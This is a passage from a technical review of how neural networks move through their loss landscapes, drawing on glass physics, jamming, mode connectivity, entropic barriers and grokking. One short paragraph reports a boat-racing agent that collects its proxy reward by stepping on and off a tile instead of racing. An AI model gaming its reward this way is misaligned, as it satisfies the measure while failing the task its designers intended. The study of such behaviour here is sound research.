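| Aging | Takes longer to reach a given value after a longer wait | Takes longer to fall to a given value after a longer wait |

The strength of SGD's noise changes during training, so the weights may slow down only because the noise has weakened. To correct for this, some researchers divide the weights' displacement by a measure of the noise.

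### Three stages in large networks

In *Comparing Dynamics*, Baity-Jesi and colleagues measured the displacement in four networks trained by SGD with a constant learning rate. The smallest had about 60,000 weights, and ResNet18, an image-recognition network, had about 20 million. The largest had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons. The training data were the MNIST and CIFAR image collections. Most runs continued long after the network classified every training image correctly.

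Training went through three stages. At first the loss hardly changed, and the displacement curves were the same for every waiting time. Then the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of time, and the network aged. The aging stopped when the loss was close to zero. From then on, the curves varied with the waiting time only because the strength of the noise changed, and they had the shape expected of diffusion. Baity-Jesi and colleagues conclude that the weights were wandering along the bottom of the loss landscape.

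The p-spin glass also ages as its energy falls. However, it keeps aging as it approaches a threshold energy above its minimum, and its displacement curves have a plateau. The networks came close to the lowest possible loss, and their curves had no plateau.

The evidence for the last stage is weaker in networks with many layers. The ResNet18 runs were too short to reach it fully, and in deeper networks of the same type, the curves for different waiting times agreed less well. Baity-Jesi and colleagues suspect the poorer agreement comes from their noise correction, which uses the noise level at the start of each interval even though that level changes during the interval.

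As a control, Baity-Jesi and colleagues cut the single hidden layer from 10,000 neurons to 10 and trained the network on CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off above zero. The displacement curves now resembled those of a glass, coinciding at short times and showing aging later. They conjecture that a phase transition separates over-parameterised networks, which bad minima do not hinder, from under-parameterised ones, whose loss landscape is rough.

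The control shows that size matters, but not that the small network was trapped. It was trapped only if a better solution existed for the same network, and with ten hidden neurons it may have been unable to fit CIFAR-10 much better than it did. Baity-Jesi and colleagues leave open whether the small network could find good minima with vastly more training time.

### Slow motion without barriers

Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the slowdown to a growing number of flat directions. Their main argument is that a p-spin glass with as many spins as these networks have weights would need an exponentially long time to cross its barriers, yet the networks reached near-zero loss in an ordinary training run. The network with 10,000 hidden neurons also aged, although theory suggests that barriers are low or absent in a layer that wide.

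This argument rules out large barriers along the route that training took, but not low barriers that SGD noise can cross or high barriers on either side of the route. The study reports no curvature measurements for these runs, so the flat directions are an inference from the motion and from earlier work on the Hessian.

Gradient descent on a single weight can age without a barrier if the minimum is singular, with zero curvature. With the loss w⁴/4 and very small steps, the weight follows dw/dt = −w³, so after a long time t it is about 1/√(2t). Halving the remaining distance to the minimum then takes three times the time already elapsed, which is 300 units at age 100 and 30,000 at age 10,000. With the loss w²/2, whose minimum has positive curvature, halving the distance takes 0.69 units at any age.

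*Subaging in underparametrized Deep Neural Networks* (Herrera Segura, Montoya and Tapias, 2022) compares aging in networks with very different numbers of minima. It reuses the three-atom prediction task, for which earlier searches had mapped the minima. Networks with about 70 weights had roughly 10 known minima with one hidden layer, 1,000 with two and 10,000 with three. All three aged at nearly the same rate. Even a network with three hidden layers of one neuron each aged, although a day-long search found only one pair of minima. The search was not exhaustive, but this landscape is clearly much simpler than that of a glass.

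Glasses with high barriers age too, so aging is poor evidence of whether a landscape is rough or smooth.

### The jamming transition

A second analogy, with jammed particles, helps explain why the number of weights matters. At low density, discs in a box can fit without overlapping, and their energy is then zero. Above a critical density some must overlap, and the packing jams into a solid with positive energy. Geiger, Spigler and colleagues (2018), in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape*, compare fitting a training example to separating two particles. Their loss is zero for any example the network classifies correctly by a set margin. An example that falls short of the margin by Δ adds Δ²/2 to the loss, just as an overlap of Δ adds Δ²/2 to the particles' energy. The number of examples per weight corresponds to the density.

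According to one argument, a large enough network cannot get stuck in a bad minimum because it has too few unsatisfied examples to create one. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, is the sum of two parts. The first part bends the loss surface upward along at most one direction for each unsatisfied example. The second comes from the curvature of the network's output and bends the surface downward along a roughly constant share of all directions. This share was about 43 per cent with tanh, a smooth activation function. A minimum needs enough upward bends to cancel the downward ones, so a bad minimum in a network with 1,000 weights requires at least about 430 unsatisfied examples. A training set smaller than that cannot produce one.

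ReLUs weaken the bound because they put kinks in the loss surface, which can hold the weights in place even where the surface curves downward. When the argument allows for these kinks, it rules out bad minima only when there are more than four weights per example.

This counting argument is not a proof, because it assumes that the share of downward directions does not vanish in large networks and that nearly all the weights affect the output. Measurements by Geiger and colleagues supported both assumptions in their own networks. However, Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018) point out in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning* that narrow layers or badly chosen starting weights can block the signal through a network. Bad minima are then easy to find, however many weights the network has.

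Geiger and colleagues tested the prediction on random inputs with random labels, using ReLU networks of about 8,000 weights. Training satisfied every example when there were fewer than 2.8 examples per weight. Above 2.9, the number of unsatisfied examples jumped to about 0.75 per weight. Runs between these values had not settled after ten million steps. The networks therefore needed only about 0.35 weights per example, less than a tenth of the number at which the argument guarantees success. Depth made little difference. Spigler and colleagues found that MNIST needed fewer weights than random data did, and that this number grew more slowly with the size of the training set.

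An under-parameterised tanh network with 2,232 weights, trained on 11,000 random examples, gives more direct evidence that training can end at a minimum. After 100 million steps, only six Hessian eigenvalues were still negative, and none was below −0.000004. The loss therefore curved downward only slightly, and in few directions, but this does not show whether the network could have reached a lower minimum elsewhere.

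The transition also affects performance on new data. Spigler and colleagues trained networks of different sizes to tell odd from even MNIST digits. As the networks grew, the error on new digits rose to a sharp peak at the transition and then fell slowly. Stopping training early removed the peak. A network that can only just fit its training data is therefore a poor choice for classifying new data, even though its training loss is close to zero.

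### Thousands of networks with thermal noise

Kerr Winter and Janssen (2025), in *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, trained about 10,000 fully connected networks to look for signs of a glass. Each network had six hidden layers and between 4,830 and 34,522 weights. The task was to sort the 60,000 MNIST training images into odd and even digits. To keep the first layer small, they reduced each image to 10 numbers. They repeated several of the measurements on CIFAR-10.

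They varied both the number of weights and the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty that adds (λ/2)Σw_i² to the loss. Without the penalty, the loss dropped to nearly zero at about 0.18 weights per example, or 10,800 weights. The second transition was at a λ of about 0.03. Above it, the penalty pulled every weight to zero, so the network's output was always zero and the loss was 0.5. Below it, runs from different starting weights ended in different minima.

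The all-zero state remains a minimum below the second transition. These networks have seven layers of weights and no biases, so multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s⁷ and the penalty by s². Very close to zero, the penalty therefore outweighs any improvement in fit, and the loss has to rise before it can fall as the weights move away from zero. Near the transition, a few runs ended in a long-lived minimum with high loss, which may have been this state.

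To study motion, Kerr Winter and Janssen first trained each network with SGD and then switched to gradient descent with artificial thermal noise. This noise is equally strong in every direction and constant over time, so the temperature is well defined. After waiting, usually for 20,000 steps, they measured how long the overlap took to fall to 0.9.

In over-parameterised networks, this relaxation time was inversely proportional to the temperature, as in free diffusion. Under-parameterised and regularised networks behaved the same way at high temperatures. At low temperatures, their relaxation time no longer depended on temperature, because the slope of the loss moved the weights more than the noise did. A glass's relaxation time grows without limit at a temperature above zero, but Kerr Winter and Janssen saw no such divergence.

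Kerr Winter and Janssen also found no caging. The displacement in under-parameterised and regularised networks had a small plateau at low temperatures, but the plateau also appeared at zero temperature, so thermal escape from a cage cannot explain it. They suggest that basins in a network's landscape vary too much in shape and size to produce the clear plateau of a glass.

The temperature results count against barrier crossing as the main source of motion, since the wait at a barrier would grow exponentially as the temperature fell. But the overlap threshold limits what these results can show. Weights have no natural threshold like the diameter of a particle, so Kerr Winter and Janssen used a small fraction of the spread of the weights, 1/500 in the under-parameterised networks. Many weights can move that far while the network stays in the same basin. Changing the threshold fifty-fold did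 not change the shape of the results, but they would still not include escapes that take longer than the runs.

One apparent glass signature came from regularisation. In the regularised networks, the overlap at long times varied with temperature as T^−0.48, close to the exponent of −0.5 in mode-coupling theory, a standard theory of glasses. The regularisation penalty alone gives the same scaling. It confines each weight to a bowl-shaped potential, where thermal noise spreads the weight over a distance proportional to √T, so the chance of finding it within a fixed threshold of its earlier value falls as 1/√T. Kerr Winter and Janssen calculated the overlap for such a potential without any training data and obtained similar values.

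They also report that the overlap fell with time as t^−0.48, which they count as agreement with mode-coupling theory. Free diffusion gives almost the same exponent, because the spread of a diffusing weight grows as √t, so this power law is not specific to glasses either. A better match is that at low temperatures the weights split into a slow group and a fast group, as particles do near the glass transition. In over-parameterised networks, though, the split appeared with MNIST but not with CIFAR-10.

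The final losses are stronger evidence of trapping than any of these measures of motion. Without regularisation, the final loss depended strongly on the starting weights, and some over-parameterised networks failed to reach near-zero loss. Others of the same size did reach it, so a better solution existed that the failed runs did not find. Some of those runs may just have been slow, since Kerr Winter and Janssen checked convergence only on a representative subset. The failures are compatible with the jamming argument, which rules out bad minima only above four weights per example, because the largest network here had 0.58.

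### Agreement and disagreement on aging

Kerr Winter and Janssen found aging at low temperatures in under-parameterised and regularised networks, but never in over-parameterised ones. Baity-Jesi and colleagues did see aging in over-parameterised networks. The difference probably comes from when each team measured. Kerr Winter and Janssen started after SGD had already brought the over-parameterised networks to near-zero loss, and at that stage Baity-Jesi and colleagues saw no aging either.

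*Glassy dynamics near the interpolation transition in deep recurrent networks* (Hertz and Tyrcha, 2024) supports this explanation with measurements. Hertz and Tyrcha trained recurrent networks, which carry information from one time step to the next, to predict the next chord in 80 Bach chorales. A network with 30 neurons per layer, too few to fit the chorales, aged throughout the run. Its displacement, corrected for noise, depended only on the ratio t/t_w. A network with 90 neurons per layer, enough to fit the chorales, aged in roughly the same way while its loss fell and stopped aging when the loss approached its final value. The noise generally grew during training, so weakening noise cannot explain the slowdown.

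| Study | Noise | Under-parameterised | Over-parameterised |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Comparing Dynamics* | SGD | Aging, with loss levelling off above zero | Aging during the descent, then diffusion |
| Herrera Segura and colleagues | SGD | Aging | Not studied |
| Kerr Winter and Janssen | Thermal | Aging at low temperature | No aging after the descent |
| Hertz and Tyrcha | SGD | Aging throughout | Aging during the descent, then interrupted |

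The studies differ on how much the weights slow down as a network ages. In the MNIST networks of Herrera Segura and colleagues, the time the weights needed to move a given distance grew with the network's age as t_w^0.71, so a network ten times older took about five times as long. In the 30-neuron network of Hertz and Tyrcha, a tenfold increase in age made it take about ten times as long. Only Hertz and Tyrcha corrected for noise, which may account for some of the difference.

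The studies also differ on motion over short times. Baity-Jesi and colleagues suggested that the curves for their ten-neuron network might follow a common course because the network was trapped in bad minima. Hertz and Tyrcha found a similar common course in all their networks, including the one that fitted the chorales, so it does not identify a trapped network. Hertz and Tyrcha compare it to "caging" in the study by Kerr Winter and Janssen, but that study reports no caging.

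Hertz and Tyrcha found that the time needed to reach a given loss appears to diverge as the network shrinks. It grew roughly as 1/(w − w_c), where w is the number of neurons per layer and w_c is the smallest number that can reach that loss. With two hidden layers and a target of 0.01 bits per output, w_c was about 64.2. By this formula, a network with 66 neurons per layer takes about 14 times as long as one with 90. A network that can only just fit its data may therefore look trapped when it is only slow. Kerr Winter and Janssen looked for a divergence as the temperature changed, not as the network shrank, so their results do not conflict with this one.

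Most of Hertz and Tyrcha's results come from single runs, although the few they repeated gave similar results. They acknowledge that the glass models do not explain why wide networks take so long to settle. The 2023 review *High-Dimensional Non-Convex Landscapes and Gradient Descent Dynamics* calls the gap between solvable models and the observed behaviour of networks an important open problem.

### What small networks leave open about large transformers

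None of the networks in these studies had attention heads, which are central to the transformer design of large language models. Hertz and Tyrcha list attention among the variations that deserve study. Kerr Winter and Janssen also used networks about a million times smaller than a model with tens of billions of weights. They did not enlarge the network and the data set together at a fixed ratio, so their results do not show whether the glass-like effects would grow or disappear with size.

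It is unclear which of the small networks a language model should resemble. A model with 70 billion weights, trained to predict 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), has about 0.005 weights per prediction. This is far below the 0.18 of the MNIST experiments, which would put the model among the under-parameterised networks that age. But the transition depends on how regular the data are, as the difference between MNIST and random labels shows. The next word in a text is often uncertain, so even an ideal model has a loss above zero. A loss that levels off above zero is therefore weaker evidence of trapping in a language model than in a digit classifier.

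Artificial thermal noise keeps moving the weights where the loss is exactly zero, whereas SGD noise vanishes there. When Kerr Winter and Janssen set the temperature to zero, the mean-square displacement of over-parameterised networks was about 10⁻¹⁶ after 100,000 steps, so the added noise had caused nearly all of their diffusion. SGD noise is also uneven, so a network trained by SGD may explore a flat region differently or leave a basin by another route.

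Both measures track only the weights, not what the network computes. If a network sorts stars from moons by location, its weights could diffuse a long way across a flat region of the loss landscape without the network starting to use shape. Small changes in a few important weights could also change the network's rule while barely affecting the average displacement. Researchers have seen aging during grokking, but even that does not by itself identify the rule a network is using.

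## Paths and barriers between trained solutions

To find out what separates two trained networks of the same design, researchers move in steps from the weights of one to the weights of the other and record the loss at each step. If the loss stays low all the way, no high loss barrier separates the two solutions. If it rises, another path between them may still keep the loss low. Tracking how fast the weights move does not provide this information.

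### Measuring a barrier

The simplest path is a straight line. At a fraction t of the way from network A to network B, the weights are (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, and the height of the barrier is

max over t of L((1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B) − ½[L(θ_A) + L(θ_B)].

In the two-weight network with loss (ab − 1)²/2, the solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) both have zero loss. The straight line between them has a barrier of 0.16, the loss at its midpoint (1.25, 1.25), but the curve ab = 1 joins them at zero loss. A high barrier on the straight line between two solutions therefore doesn't rule out a lower path, and finding one low-loss path is enough to rule out a high energetic barrier between them.

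### The straight line from start to finish

The probe also works on a single run, with the random starting weights at one end of the line and the trained weights at the other. *Qualitatively Characterizing Neural Network Optimization Problems* applied it to seven models, including image classifiers and a recurrent network trained on text. In most of them, the loss fell smoothly along the whole line. A convolutional network had one low, fairly wide barrier near its starting weights. The line for a generative model passed through a local minimum with high error, which SGD had avoided by taking a different route.

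A smooth descent along this line means that no obstacle lay directly between the start and the place where training ended, but that place may still be a poor solution. In Hofmann's tilted double well, for example, a run that starts at x = 0.2 moves straight into the right-hand minimum, the worse of the two, with the loss falling all the way. The seven models were also chosen for their good performance, and the paper acknowledges that harder problems may look different. The experimenters did find a barrier on the line between two separately trained solutions.

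### Curved paths of low loss

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a method from molecular physics to look for a way around such barriers. The method begins with a chain of points on the straight line between two trained networks. Gradient descent then moves each point downhill, but only at right angles to the chain, so that the points do not slide towards the two ends. Where the loss between neighbouring points is still too high, the method adds points. The highest loss on the finished chain is an upper limit on the barrier.

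They trained ten networks of each design, starting from different random weights. Any two of the deeper networks shared at most 70 per cent of their mistakes on test images, so the networks had learned different functions. The table gives averages for some of the designs.

| Network | Images | Training loss at the minima | Highest training loss on the path | Largest rise in test error (percentage points) |
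|---|---|---|---|---|
| One convolutional layer, 12 channels | CIFAR-10 | 0.543 | 0.638 | 2.2 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.5 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.5 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-100 | 0.353 | 0.544 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-56 | CIFAR-100 | 0.043 | 0.298 | 2.0 |
| DenseNet-100 | CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.8 |

An untrained network has a loss of 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100, so the barriers are low by comparison. But "essentially no barriers" overstates some of the CIFAR-100 results. The path found between two ResNet-56 networks reached a loss of 0.298, seven times the loss at its ends. During training, the loss first fell below that level at epoch 71 of 136, so crossing by this path would undo about half of the run's progress, measured in epochs. A better path may exist, since the method can get stuck on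 a poor one.

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found that a path with a single bend is often enough to connect two trained networks while keeping the loss low. They repeatedly picked a random point on the path and moved the bend to lower the loss there. On the straight line between two VGG-16 networks, test error on CIFAR-10 rose to 90 per cent, no better than guessing among ten classes. Training loss and test error stayed nearly constant along the bent paths. These paths are not unique, since two searches between the same endpoints, which were 50 units apart, placed the bend at points 29.6 units apart.

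Spare neurons help explain these paths, as they do in Freeman and Bruna's theorem on wide layers. Draxler and colleagues describe two hidden neurons that cannot swap roles without the network misclassifying an example. If a third neuron stands in for one of them during the swap, the loss does not have to rise.

A path without a high barrier can still be hard for training to follow. *The energy landscape of a simple neural network* (2017) traced paths between local minima and a global minimum in a network with 136 weights. The loss along them was flat and slightly bumpy until it dropped suddenly near the global minimum. This resembles Levinthal's golf course, a flat landscape with no slope to guide a search towards the hole. The larger studies joined networks that had all trained successfully, so they offer little evidence about how a run stuck at a high loss could reach a better solution.

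### Straight paths after matching the neurons

Some barriers on the straight line between two networks arise because the networks have the same neurons in a different order. Suppose a network computes |x| by adding two ReLUs, one with input weight 1 and the other with −1. A second network has the same neurons in reverse order. Averaging their weights gives both neurons an input weight of zero, so the output is zero for every x. If we first swap the second network's neurons, the two networks are identical and the barrier disappears.

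Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that there is usually no barrier on the straight line between two SGD solutions once the neurons of one are reordered to match the other's. This is difficult to test because a network with three layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orderings.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, search for the order of one network's units that brings its weights as close as possible to those of the other. Finding the best order for all layers at once is NP-hard in deeper networks, so their fastest method reorders one layer at a time and repeats until nothing improves. This takes seconds to minutes and does not use the training data. It removed the barrier between networks trained on MNIST and between very wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.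 At standard width, a barrier remained on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much larger image collection, reordering cut the barrier by 67 per cent.

*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) reports the same dependence on width. It isn't clear whether narrow networks learn different solutions or the searches miss the right ordering of neurons, because there are too many orderings to check. In a theoretical analysis of two-layer ReLU students of a teacher network, *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, Zhan, Li and Wu find that the barrier left after matching does not fall steadily as the student widens.

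Averaging can itself create a barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) shows that neurons in an averaged network vary less from input to input than those in the original networks, and are nearly constant in the deep layers. If two matched neurons have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, their average has only 75 per cent of that variance. If ten successive layers each lost a quarter of their variance, about 6 per cent would remain. A high loss on the line may therefore result from this drop in variance, even if the two networks use similar features.

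Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect by a straight line, so the conjecture applies to the solutions SGD tends to find, not to the whole landscape. They also could not find straight connections early in training. Where the conjecture does hold, many apparently separate minima are reordered versions of points in one low-loss region. A large number of minima is then poor evidence that training can get trapped, because most of them are no better than the others.

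### Why training stays at one solution

Training does not wander from one solution to another, even if low-loss paths join them. This is partly because the solutions have nearly equal loss, so moving between them would barely lower it. Noise could still carry the weights along a path, but with millions of directions to move in, a random walk would rarely follow one particular route. Di Carlo and colleagues argue that the curvature on either side of the path also creates a force that pushes the weights back.

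In their toy valley, V(x, y) = g(y)x²/2, which is narrower where g(y) is larger, noise of temperature T gives x a mean square of T/g(y). The slope along y pushes with a force of −½g′(y)x², which averages to −½T g′(y)/g(y). This is the force that would come from an effective potential

V_eff(y) = ½T ln g(y).

(Di Carlo and colleagues omit the factor of ½, which does not affect their argument.)

Quadrupling the curvature in one steep direction only makes the narrow stretch half as likely as the wide one. But a network has many steep directions, and quadrupling the curvature in 100 of them makes the narrow stretch 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times less likely than the wide one, even though the loss on the floor is the same in both.

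Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, using the path-finding method of Draxler and colleagues. The loss was often lower along the paths than at the endpoints, but the curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints. The drop in loss does not explain all of this rise, although lower loss can go with higher curvature, because the loss fell only at the start of the path and then stayed about level while the curvature kept rising.

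They then placed networks partway along a path and trained them with a modified SGD that takes 15 ordinary steps and then moves the weights back to the nearest point on the path. The networks drifted to the nearer endpoint, even though this raised their loss slightly. Moving the weights back after every step would have removed this drift, because the force behind it builds up while the weights move off the path. The networks drifted faster with smaller batches and higher learning rates, as expected of a force caused by noise.

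The experiment isolates the push along the path, but it does not reproduce ordinary training. Without the projection, the networks left the path in other directions. The search method is also more likely to find some paths than others, so a path without a rise in curvature may exist. Di Carlo and colleagues found a similar rise on straight lines between networks that had shared the first part of their training. Networks that shared more of their training had a lower loss barrier between them at the end, but the rise in curvature remained even when they had shared enough to remove most of that barrier. This suggests energetic barriers matter more early in training and entropic ones later.

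Di Carlo and colleagues propose, but did not test, that entropic barriers keep SGD away from solutions that fit the training data but generalise poorly. The same barriers would keep a network in a shortcut solution if it lay in the wider part of the valley.

### How the optimiser affects the solutions found

Another optimiser may reach solutions that SGD misses. Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a quasi-Newton method in *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*. The quasi-Newton method uses an estimate of the curvature to choose its direction and has no batch noise. They trained four kinds of small network on MNIST. For each set of solutions, they searched for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs by bending the straight line between each pair with ten sine waves.

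The quasi-Newton method reached much lower training losses than SGD, but its solutions generally had higher barriers between them, except in the autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input. In the other three networks, the quasi-Newton solutions also generalised worse when allowed to fit the training data fully. SGD was trapped in the sense that it missed solutions with lower training loss, but missing them did not harm its performance on new images. The two optimisers differ in more than noise, so the comparison does not show which difference was responsible.

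Huang and colleagues used Hessian null-space continuation to move trained networks along flat directions. The method explores the region around a single solution, and experimenters can steer it towards a chosen property while the networks' outputs stay nearly the same.

They applied it to a vision transformer with 22 million weights and steered the network to process images as differently as possible from the original. The weights changed by only 1.3 per cent in length, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. Yet the network's internal activity became less similar to the original's than an untrained network's was. A low-loss region can therefore contain networks with very different internal computations.

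Behaviour can also change along such a path. In a simple boat-racing game, an agent was supposed to travel clockwise around a track, but it could also collect its proxy reward, given for entering certain tiles, by stepping on and off one tile. Huang and colleagues began with ten agents that raced as intended and searched for different behaviour with the same proxy reward. Three of the ten ended up stepping on and off the tile and making no progress around the track.

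The reward was the same for both behaviours, so it put no barrier between them. However, the search was steered, so it does not show how often ordinary training would make the same change. Huang and colleagues checked the outputs on a limited set of inputs, and their method explores only the region around one solution.

### Networks that rely on different cues

For a network that has learned a shortcut, the important path leads to the intended solution. According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Juneja and colleagues showed in 2022 that straight-line connectivity can fail even between fine-tuned networks. Di Carlo and colleagues cite the 2022 work as evidence that networks in the same basin generalise in similar ways. Huang and colleagues report that Lubana and co-authors found in 2023 that a low-loss straight line between two networks can indicate whether they respond to the same input features,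 and that curved low-loss paths can join networks that respond to different features.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how both can be true. Suppose it tells stars from moons by computing a²s + b²p, where s is +1 or −1 depending on the shape and p is +1 or −1 depending on the location. In the training pictures, s and p always agree, so the loss is (a² + b² − 1)²/2. The weights (1, 0) give the shape rule and (0, 1) the location rule. Halfway along the straight line between them, at (0.5, 0.5), the loss is 0.125. But the loss is zero everywhere on the circle a² + b² = 1, which joins the two rules.

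Now suppose someone fine-tunes the location rule, starting from a = 0.01 and b close to 1. If shape and position still agree in every new picture, the loss is almost zero and there is practically no slope towards the shape rule. If they disagree in a fraction q of the pictures, b settles quickly and a grows according to

da/dt = 8q(1 − q)a(1 − a²).

When half the pictures are in disagreement, a reaches 0.9 at about time 2.7. When only 1 in 100 are, it reaches 0.9 at about time 67. The loss falls throughout in both cases, so the barrier on the original straight line does not mean that the loss has to rise during fine-tuning.

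This suggests that replacing a shortcut depends mainly on whether, and how often, the new data include cases where the shortcut and the intended rule give different answers. More training on data where both rules work may leave the network relying on the shortcut. If the loss stays low along the straight line between the network's weights before and after fine-tuning, the network may still use the shortcut, although the results of Huang and colleagues make it unwise to infer the mechanism from closeness in weight space alone. The toy model has only two weights, and it does not show how long the change would take in a large network.

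### The trade between loss and volume

The entropic force favours wide regions of weight space. Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, gives a related rule for Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner does not follow a slope. It assigns every setting of the weights a probability that depends on how well that setting predicts the data, so a region can gain probability by having a low loss or by containing many good settings. For n training examples, each region has a free energy of approximately

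F = nL + λ log n,

where L is the lowest average loss in the region, measured with natural logarithms, and λ is its learning coefficient. The region with the lower F is more probable, and a difference of ΔF makes it e^ΔF times as probable.

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume of low-loss weights shrinks as the loss threshold is lowered toward the minimum. Near a minimum, the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the lowest value is proportional to ε^λ, up to logarithmic factors. With n examples, weights remain plausible if their loss is within about 1/n of the lowest value. The volume of plausible weights is therefore proportional to n^(−λ), up to the same factors, and its negative logarithm has leading term λ log n.

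An ordinary minimum in d weights, which curves upward in every direction, has λ = d/2. Singular minima have a smaller λ. The network with loss (ab − 1)²/2 has two weights but λ = ½ on the curve ab = 1, because the loss rises in just one direction. For the loss x⁴, λ is ¼.

Suppose a simple rule and a more accurate rule compete, and the accurate rule has a loss lower by 0.001 but a λ higher by 30. Such a gap in loss could arise if one example in 5,000 were an exception that cost the simple rule a loss of 5. The accurate rule becomes more probable when

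0.001n > 30 ln n,

which, for data sets of realistic size, means above about 386,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, its advantage in loss is worth 100 but its disadvantage in volume costs 345, so the simple rule is favoured by a factor of e²⁴⁵. With a million examples, the figures are 1,000 and 414, and the accurate rule is favoured by e⁵⁸⁶. The formula leaves out smaller terms. A constant difference of 10 in F would move the crossing point by about 11,000 examples.

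This could explain why a network would hold a shortcut that is slightly worse than the intended solution, and why more data could reverse the preference. But it concerns Bayesian probabilities, which SGD need not follow and which don't account for how long it takes to get from one region to another. A network that has settled on the simple rule will keep it after the data set passes 386,000 examples unless training finds a path out of that region.

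SGD also differs from Bayesian sampling in its noise. In the Bayesian formula, the number of training examples, n, multiplies the loss, so doubling the data halves the temperature. Doubling the data does not have this effect in SGD if the learning rate and batch size stay fixed. SGD noise is also uneven, so training may not visit regions in proportion to their Bayesian probability.

Gradient descent and Bayesian learning can perform very differently on parities. The average gradient gives gradient descent almost no information about which parity is correct, but a Bayesian learner that considers every parity would soon identify the correct one, because the others mispredict some examples.

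## Experiments in which a network escapes after a long delay

Some networks fit their training examples early but fail on new examples for a long time, then suddenly get those right too. Researchers call this grokking. In these cases training leaves a poor solution for a better one, so experimenters can measure the delay and test what shortens it.

### Grokking on modular addition

Modular addition works like addition on a clock. On a clock with 67 hours, 60 + 10 is 3. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and trains on part, often half, of the table of 67 × 67 = 4,489 sums. The remaining sums are used to test whether it has learned the rule.

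Power and colleagues reported grokking on tasks of this kind in 2022. In *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025) describe a transformer that soon answered nearly every training example correctly while its test accuracy stayed very low. After much more training, test accuracy jumped to almost 100 per cent.

Changes inside the network seem to begin long before the sudden jump in accuracy. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Nanda and colleagues (2023) among those who explain grokking by competition between two circuits, a fast-forming one that memorises the examples and a slow-forming one that computes the rule. The network's output is the highest-scoring answer, so a growing correct signal has little effect on accuracy until the correct answer outscores the wrong ones, which can happen on many examples at about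 the same time. If the second circuit grows throughout the delay, the escape results from gradual change rather than a single chance jump over a barrier.

### Estimating how many networks memorise

Zhang, Shang and colleagues compare the delay to the slow relaxation of a glass. To test the idea, they estimated the entropy of memorising and generalising networks. Entropy here is the logarithm of the volume of weight settings with a given training loss and test accuracy, so an entropy 10 higher means a volume e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as large.

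Random sampling would almost never find a network with low training loss, so the study used Wang–Landau sampling, a method from physics. It sorts networks into bins by training loss and test accuracy, and moves a simulated particle through weight space. Each visit to a bin raises that bin's score, and a force pushes the particle towards bins with lower scores. Larger bins get more visits until their higher scores offset their size. When the particle visits all bins equally often, the differences between their scores equal the differences between their entropies.

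Zhang, Shang and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer and three rules, using up to 80 million updates per rule. For x + y and x² + y, both modulo 67, generalising networks filled far more of weight space than memorising ones at the same low training loss. The entropy did not dip on the way from memorising to generalising, and the training loss did not have to rise. They conclude that no barrier separates the two. In their account, the optimiser lowers the training loss so fast that the network ends up in a rare memorising state, much as a rapidly cooled liquid becomes a glass. The gradients there are tiny, so the network takes a long time to reach the more common states that generalise.

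However, counting networks by loss and accuracy can miss a bottleneck. Suppose a narrow passage joins two regions, one containing networks with test accuracies from 0 to 60 per cent and the other from 40 to 100 per cent. The combined count would have no gap, even though the passage is hard to find. The result therefore rules out a barrier that is visible in loss and accuracy, but not every narrow passage between the solutions.

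### Aging, and a shorter delay after swapping weights

Chan and colleagues looked for signs of glass-like behavior in how the weights moved. They trained the same kind of transformer on x² + y modulo 67, with 20 runs per setting, using AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step (weight decay). Every step used the whole training set, so there was no batch noise. They instead added random changes to the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.00001 per weight, to see whether copies of a network would drift apart.

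The net distance the weights moved in 20 epochs fell about a hundredfold in the first 100 epochs and another hundredfold by epoch 10,000. Copies of the network that separated at the start of training became less alike in two steps, with a plateau while the network was memorising. Copies that separated after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for much longer. Chan and colleagues interpret the two steps as glassy relaxation and the effect of separation time as aging.

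The similarity of the late copies is weak evidence that anything confined them. If the noise acts once per epoch, its total effect after 10,000 epochs is only about 0.001 per weight. Typical weights are 0.065, so two copies that merely diffused would still have a correlation of 0.9998. Chan and colleagues also found that the weights moved in nearly straight lines after memorisation, which suggests a slow slide down a gentle slope rather than caging.

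They then tried randomly swapping weights, as physicists swap particles to speed up simulated glasses. Whenever a layer's weights moved in too straight a line, the method swapped random pairs of them, and it undid the swaps if the training loss rose above its value at the start of training. Networks generalised after about 650 epochs with swapping, compared with about 3,000 with AdamW. Adding much larger random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, had a similar effect.

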